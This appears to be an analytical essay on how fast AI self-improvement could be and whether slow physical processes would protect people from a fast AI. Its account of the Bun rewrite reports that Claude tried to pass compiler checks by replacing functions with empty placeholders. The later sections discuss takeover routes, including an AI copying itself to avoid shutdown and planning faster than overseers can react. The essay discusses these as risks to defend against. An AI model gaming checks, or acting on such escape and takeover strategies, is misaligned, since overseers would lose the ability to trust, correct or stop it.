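Developers can improve AI in several ways, and one round of improvement can take from seconds to decades, depending on the method. The fastest method changes only the scaffold, the software that gives a model instructions and tools.

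| What the developer does | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| Rewrites a scaffold | seconds |
| Tests a change on small models | hours to days |
| Trains a large model from scratch | months |
| Makes chips from a finished design in an existing plant | roughly three to five months |
| Builds a new chip plant | about three and a half years for TSMC in Arizona |
| Develops a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines | decades |

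Ord doubts that the fast loops could sustain an explosion alone. A model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may find some improvements, but it will probably soon run out unless the model itself changes too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect "growth spurts" for the same reason. If a training method has two stages that each use half of the computing, making one stage infinitely efficient only halves the total computing needed. This is Amdahl's law applied to algorithms. An AI might speed up progress dramatically for a while and then stall on the stage it cannot improve.

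Large training runs take months mainly because companies have a limited number of chips. By Epoch AI's latency formula, with the same batch size, layers and delays as before, a trillion-parameter model could be trained on 20 trillion tokens in about six hours if bandwidth were unlimited. The run needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so finishing it that fast would take over a million B300 GPUs running at half their peak speed. A company with that many chips might prefer to spend months training a much larger model. The generation time is therefore partly a choice, and better algorithms could shorten it by reducing the computation each model needs.

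Chip production is harder to speed up than software development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. New chip plants would eventually raise that rate, but they take time to build. Rapid improvement would therefore start with software, and its extent would depend on how much computing power AI research needs.

### Can more thinking replace more computing power?

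AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. If AI provided millions of extra researchers but no extra chips, they might design each experiment more carefully and learn more from it, or they might spend longer waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is closer to the truth.

In their model, the quality of a company's algorithms, A, improves at the rate

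dA/dt = θA^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here K is the computing power available for research, L is the amount of human or AI labour, F combines them into research effort, and θ is a constant. A low φ means new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and a λ below 1 means researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.

The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimizing company will use σ% more computing per researcher. If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing well enough for research effort to keep growing with a fixed number of chips. An explosion in algorithm quality then happens if φ + λ is greater than 1, which other researchers have found possible. If σ is below 1, a fixed number of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers the company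 runs. An explosion then requires φ itself to be above 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible because it would mean a human team of constant size could produce an explosion without any help from AI.

They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured research computing directly, σ was 2.58, which suggests that labour can easily replace computing. When they instead measured it by the number of experiments it could support at the size of the company's largest training runs, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

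The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive. Companies bought far more computing per researcher. If research progress depends on the total amount of computing, this looks like substituting computing for researchers, but if it depends on full-size experiments, companies seem to have had to keep paying for them.

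The data are too weak to choose between these explanations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of full-size experiments a company could run is therefore constant in their data, which makes the second estimate especially unreliable, as they acknowledge. Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not change σ if the true ratio was constant, but it could if the true ratio changed over time.

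The first estimate also falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line, when computing prices are calculated differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers or twice the chips.

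Small experiments could ease the bottleneck. If a result from a model a thousandth the size reliably predicts what a full-size model will do, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Human researchers already do this, which helps explain past progress. Small experiments would lead to an explosion only if AI kept getting better at using them to predict how large models behave.

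Even excellent new algorithms might need more chips before they were useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computing. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it any further has no effect. They add that researchers may have found methods that suit large models only because companies kept building larger ones. With a fixed number of chips, AI researchers might look for different improvements.

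### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing. Suppose a new model is slightly more capable. It raises research effort, which improves algorithms, which make the next model more capable. Acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

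One analysis measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimated the return to research at about 1, because algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year while the main inputs to research had also roughly tripled. Past models suggest that the effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5 when capability is measured on an exponential scale. The remaining factor is the effect of capability on research productivity. For the three factors to multiply to at least 1, it must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a one-point rise in the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

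To estimate the actual increase, they compared two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or a 9% gain. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

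The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and labour is only part of what research needs. But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms get ten times as efficient each year. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9%. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster, the return to research may be below 1 and the threshold above 15%.

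The calculation therefore gives modest evidence that AI progress could not yet sustain its own acceleration. The feedback appears to be getting stronger, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. Ord cautions that a measurement over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because the feedback could strengthen or weaken later.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be limited to some kinds of work. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster. Gains on such tasks could be enough to speed up AI research while progress on less clearly defined work remained slow.

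### How much has AI research sped up?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of published papers, given the code and data. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than deciding what to study, so this shows progress on one part of research.

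In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share was under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research has become. By Amdahl's law, if that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead. Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration by September.

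Faster coding has already moved the delay to code review. People at Anthropic now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's figure that each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that is not a reason to expect models to improve eight times as fast.

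The best outside estimate comes from METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The review's main conclusion was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR interviewed staff and had access to internal data, including the scores of unreleased models.

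Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other uncertainties, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and found that the acceleration was not explained by growth in computing power. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that work done by AI alone could soon matter more.

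The estimate is broadly compatible with Anthropic's September finding, because its range includes values well below two and METR's review continued until late October. It also fits the pattern of large gains on individual tasks and smaller gains overall. In informal polls, some employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast.

The figure warrants caution. The index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis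 within weeks.

A twofold acceleration is large compared with earlier forecasts. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong forecasting record) gave 8%. METR's review measured benchmark scores rather than effective compute, so its results are only loosely comparable with these forecasts, but the top of its range is already threefold.

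The Decoder reports that Anthropic considered a scenario in which shortages of energy and chips slow AI progress, which it thought unlikely because it saw no sign of a slowdown yet. But growth can look exponential until shortly before a limit takes effect, so past progress is weak evidence about when that will happen. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for training new models. This would help outsiders see whether faster progress comes from shorter generations, which have a minimum length, or from larger gains in each one.

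## Does a slow physical world make a fast thinker less dangerous?

A slow physical world makes a fast thinker less dangerous only if its plan depends on slow steps and people use the delay to stop it. Testing a new drug takes years. But on 6 May 2010, computers trading with one another drove American share prices down by 5% to 6% within minutes, and prices recovered almost as quickly. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous a fast AI would be is about which of these cases it would more closely resemble.

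### Are the physical limits too high to matter?

In the 2022 LessWrong post *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was*, Noosphere89 argued that physics makes a sudden AI takeover very unlikely. In the discussion that followed, Noosphere89 called the Landauer limit a "firebreak" because an AI would need more hardware and energy before it could become vastly more capable, as Cannell had also argued.

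One reader replied that such bounds are "vacuous". The reader multiplied Lloyd's figure for one kilogram by the mass of the Earth and got 3 × 10⁶⁵ operations per second, then admitted at the end of the reply that the correct answer is 3 × 10⁷⁵ and asked whether anyone had noticed. Both numbers are so far above the speed of any existing computer that an error of ten orders of magnitude does not affect the argument. The reader also asked why it would matter if an intelligence explosion took a week instead of a day.

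Noosphere89 answered that the post was about ordinary computers, which face a much stricter limit because they erase bits. This is a fair answer, since such machines could improve only about 100,000-fold on a fixed power supply. But that improvement would still leave plenty of room for danger, and better algorithms could get more out of the same hardware. Noosphere89 did not claim that the limit made AI safe. The post's author expected a takeover to need several years, thought this might still be too fast for the public to realize what was happening, and put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 30% to 60%.

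Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could win without getting near the physical limits. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that besides thinking faster, it could work without sleep, copy itself and share experiences between copies. They think being far better than people in one or two respects might give it a decisive advantage, and they cite the Spanish conquistadors as people who used relatively small advantages to dominate others.

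The conquest of Mexico shows that a takeover can be slow and still succeed. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 and took more than two years to capture the Aztec capital, relying on sailing ships and men on foot. But he had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of the defenders, so the example is weak evidence that better planning alone would be enough.

### Would the rest of the world slow AI down?

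The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades, even if the technology improves quickly. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around them, which took decades.

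In slides for a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan divides the path from a new capability to its effects on society into four stages, each with its own obstacles.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A capable system may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and some uses are risky |
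| Adaptation | Highly personalized products | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives further examples. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier technology had already made efficient, while regulation and other outside constraints still delay the rest.

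*AI is not normal technology* accepts that adoption is slow where safety matters, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay understates how much AI could change human life. The sharpest disagreement is about AI that improves itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce systems so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do become irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement.

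Neither argument is conclusive. Redesigning an AI system can't make concrete harden faster, but a more capable system may find a plan that doesn't need concrete.

The two sides later wrote a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI able to do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers could build such a system in a laboratory, and think it would have to learn from the real world, which would limit how quickly it could improve.

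They use their argument about slow adoption to predict jobs and economic growth, not to show that AI is safe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital may need years to introduce an AI system because it has to train staff and satisfy regulators, but someone who wants to shut down the hospital's computers can skip those steps. Their case for safety relies on defenders using the same tools to keep up with attackers.

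### Choosing the fastest route

The average delay across the economy is a poor guide to how quickly an optimizer could act, because an optimizer can choose the fastest plan that achieves enough for its goal. Suppose there are a hundred ways to gain control of a company, and ninety-nine take ten years while one takes two weeks. The average is nearly ten years, but an optimizer that knows about the fastest way and can make it work needs only two weeks.

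The table compares five kinds of action that an optimizer might use.

| Route | Time for one round | Slowest step | Would more thinking shorten that step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | Microseconds to milliseconds | Sending signals between exchanges | Hardly at all |
| Software changes | Minutes to days | Testing and approval | Partly, because fewer mistakes mean fewer tests |
| Persuasion | Seconds to months | Waiting for people to reply, decide and act | Partly, because better arguments may need fewer attempts |
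| Drug development | About ten years | Clinical trials | Partly, because more effective drugs need smaller trials |
| Industrial build-up | About a year per doubling with present technology | Building factories and power supplies | Partly, because better designs can be quicker to build |

The times differ by up to fourteen orders of magnitude, and the routes also lead to different outcomes. Trading can earn money quickly but cannot build a power station. An optimizer can combine routes, for example by using money from trading to hire people or rent computers. The plan then takes at least as long as its slowest unavoidable step.

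Whether an AI can avoid slow physical steps depends on its goal. An AI trying to cure a disease would have to wait for patients to recover. An AI trying to stop people from switching it off might only need to copy itself to computers they don't control, and it could carry out slower plans later.

A fast optimizer could use slow machinery by persuading people who already know how to operate it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, an optimizer with money could offer people something they want. A construction company, for example, usually builds what the customer pays for without asking about the customer's long-term plans.

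### When computers trade faster than people can react

A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button after seeing a light. A trading program that makes a decision every 10 microseconds can make 25,000 decisions in that time. The "flash crash" of May 2010 shows what can happen when many such programs react to one another.

US regulators later found that at 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the fast programs traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

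An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. In the meantime, some individual shares had traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Regulators responded by adding more pauses. They first required a five-minute halt in any major share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes, and later replaced this rule with limits on how far prices can move. They also tightened the rules for stopping the whole market. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 at most times of the trading day has triggered a 15-minute halt. This happened four times in March 2020.

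The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out what was going wrong, but it helped because people had decided in advance what a computer should do if prices fell too quickly. An exchange is unusually easy to protect this way because it controls where trades happen and a sudden fall in price is easy to measure. An AI that copied itself between a company's servers might not produce such a clear signal.

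### A year of programming in eleven days

Large software projects used to take so long that people had plenty of time to notice them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a recent exception. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026, he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. The original contained 535,496 lines of code. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year, but Claude finished in 11 days under his supervision, about 33 times as fast.

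Sumner spent about three hours working out the translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. He then set many copies of Claude to work on all 1,448 files. Within two minutes, the copies were interfering with one another's work, so he changed their instructions. Once the process was running properly, Claude wrote up to 1,300 lines per minute. Two other copies checked each piece of code for mistakes.

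None of the code worked at first. The compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, found about 16,000 errors, and 64 copies of Claude divided them up. At one point, Claude tried to remove errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, and Sumner changed the instructions again. When the full tests began, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 were still failing, and on 14 May the new version passed on all six platforms that Bun supports.

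The finished change added about a million lines. At the peak rate, writing them would have taken 13 hours, or 5% of the 11 days. Most of the remaining time went to finding and fixing errors. Writing the code instantly would therefore have saved less than a day, while a model that made fewer errors could have saved much more.

The task suited an AI unusually well. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and about a million automatic checks worked with either language. Human teams usually find rewrites harder because they keep adding features to the old version while they translate it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take over two years for this reason. A project that takes 11 days leaves little time for the old version to change, so there are fewer new features to translate.

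Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success. But Willison found in July that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code already contained the Rust version, which Bun had so far released only in its test channel. The new code had reached apparently millions of devices within about two months, and their owners never had to decide whether to adopt it. This is a clear exception to the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

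### Why faster coding has not produced as much more software

Studies of ordinary software development show much smaller gains in finished products. In 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Another study, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers and found that they made 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which someone usually has to review before it is added.

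The gain appears to shrink as work gets closer to the user. Coding activity rose to as much as 2.8 times its earlier level, pull requests to 2.09 times and releases to 1.3 times. The comparison is loose because the studies covered different developers.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much the work other than coding limits releases. If coding became 2.8 times as fast, everything else took as long as before, and releases rose 1.3-fold, then coding had made up 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then increase releases only 1.56-fold. The real share could be quite different, because producing more code is not the same as coding faster, and the 2.8 figure comes from the largest increase the study found (180%).

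The bottlenecks would slow some projects more than others. Many software companies have to decide what to build, get several people to agree and avoid upsetting customers, but Sumner had a fixed goal, good tests and the authority to accept the result. An optimizer choosing its own approach would look for projects like his, though it would probably still run into bottlenecks if its plan involved the physical world. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a biological attack, for instance, requires materials, specialized equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from written instructions.

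### Does delay give people time to respond?

A delay protects people only if

time before the harm becomes irreversible > time to notice + time to decide + time to act

Suppose an AI's plan takes 60 days. If people notice it on day 50 and need two weeks to agree on a response, the plan succeeds. If the same plan took a year and they still noticed it on day 50, they would agree on a response with ten months to spare. Slowing the plan therefore helps a great deal if people are watching, but not at all if they notice only after it has succeeded.

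A fast planner can also act while people are still deciding how to respond. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each takes a day to carry out, whoever plans it. A human organization that needs a week to plan each step before carrying it out would take 160 days. A fast AI could plan the next step while carrying out the current one and finish in 20 days. Opponents who need a week for each decision could make 22 decisions during the human plan but only two during the AI's.

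At the 10,000-fold speed advantage that Yudkowsky and Soares claim, an AI would have over 190 years to think during a week of human discussion. Even a tenfold advantage would give it ten weeks. It could use the time to prepare for what people might do next. If people had ten possible responses to each step, preparing for every sequence of three responses would take 1,000 plans, which many copies working together could manage, but preparing for every sequence of ten would take 10 billion. So the AI would probably prepare in detail only for the next few steps, and it could still be wrong about what people knew or could do.

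People can also prepare in advance, as the trading halts show. A company could limit how much money an AI system can spend, which computers it can reach and how many copies of itself it can run, and use software to stop the system if it exceeds a limit. In the joint statement published by Asterisk, both sides agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. Requiring a person's approval before an AI system acts deliberately adds a delay.

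Such delays are easier to remove than physical ones. A company cannot make cells divide faster by changing its rules, but it can stop checking every action an AI takes, and it may feel it has little choice if its competitors have already stopped. These delays could therefore shrink without any new technology.

### Are large projects easier to stop?

The best reason to find a slow physical world reassuring is that large projects are hard to hide. A chip plant or a power station needs land, equipment and a large workforce, and satellites can photograph it during construction, however fast the optimizer behind it thinks. Officials can refuse a permit, block a shipment or cut off the electricity.

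Governments already use physical bottlenecks in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor note that countries have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to make biological attacks harder. But they see no equivalent bottleneck for AI itself, because the main techniques are public and freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

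The longer a secret plan takes, the more likely it is to be discovered. If outsiders have a 1% chance each day of discovering and stopping it, a 30-day plan succeeds 74% of the time, and a three-year plan succeeds about once in 60,000 attempts. An optimizer that had to work in secret would therefore have a strong reason to choose short plans, and a plan that required years of construction would probably fail.

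A slow physical world offers less protection if the AI can work openly. Tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War, and most did not know they were helping to make an atomic bomb. A robot factory looks the same whether its robots will serve customers or help an AI gain power. It may also create jobs and profits, so the people best placed to stop it may want it to grow.

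Rapid growth also leaves less time to act once a project is large enough to notice. A project that keeps doubling is about a thousandth of its final size when it has ten doublings left. People who notice it then have ten years to respond if each doubling takes a year, but only 20 weeks if each takes two weeks, as in the fastest solar designs.

Rapid improvement in AI software might not be visible from outside, because it could happen on chips a company already owns. Both sides in the joint statement agreed that such progress would be dangerous in secret, and that governments should watch for it. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but officials would need information from inside the company to know what the computers were doing.
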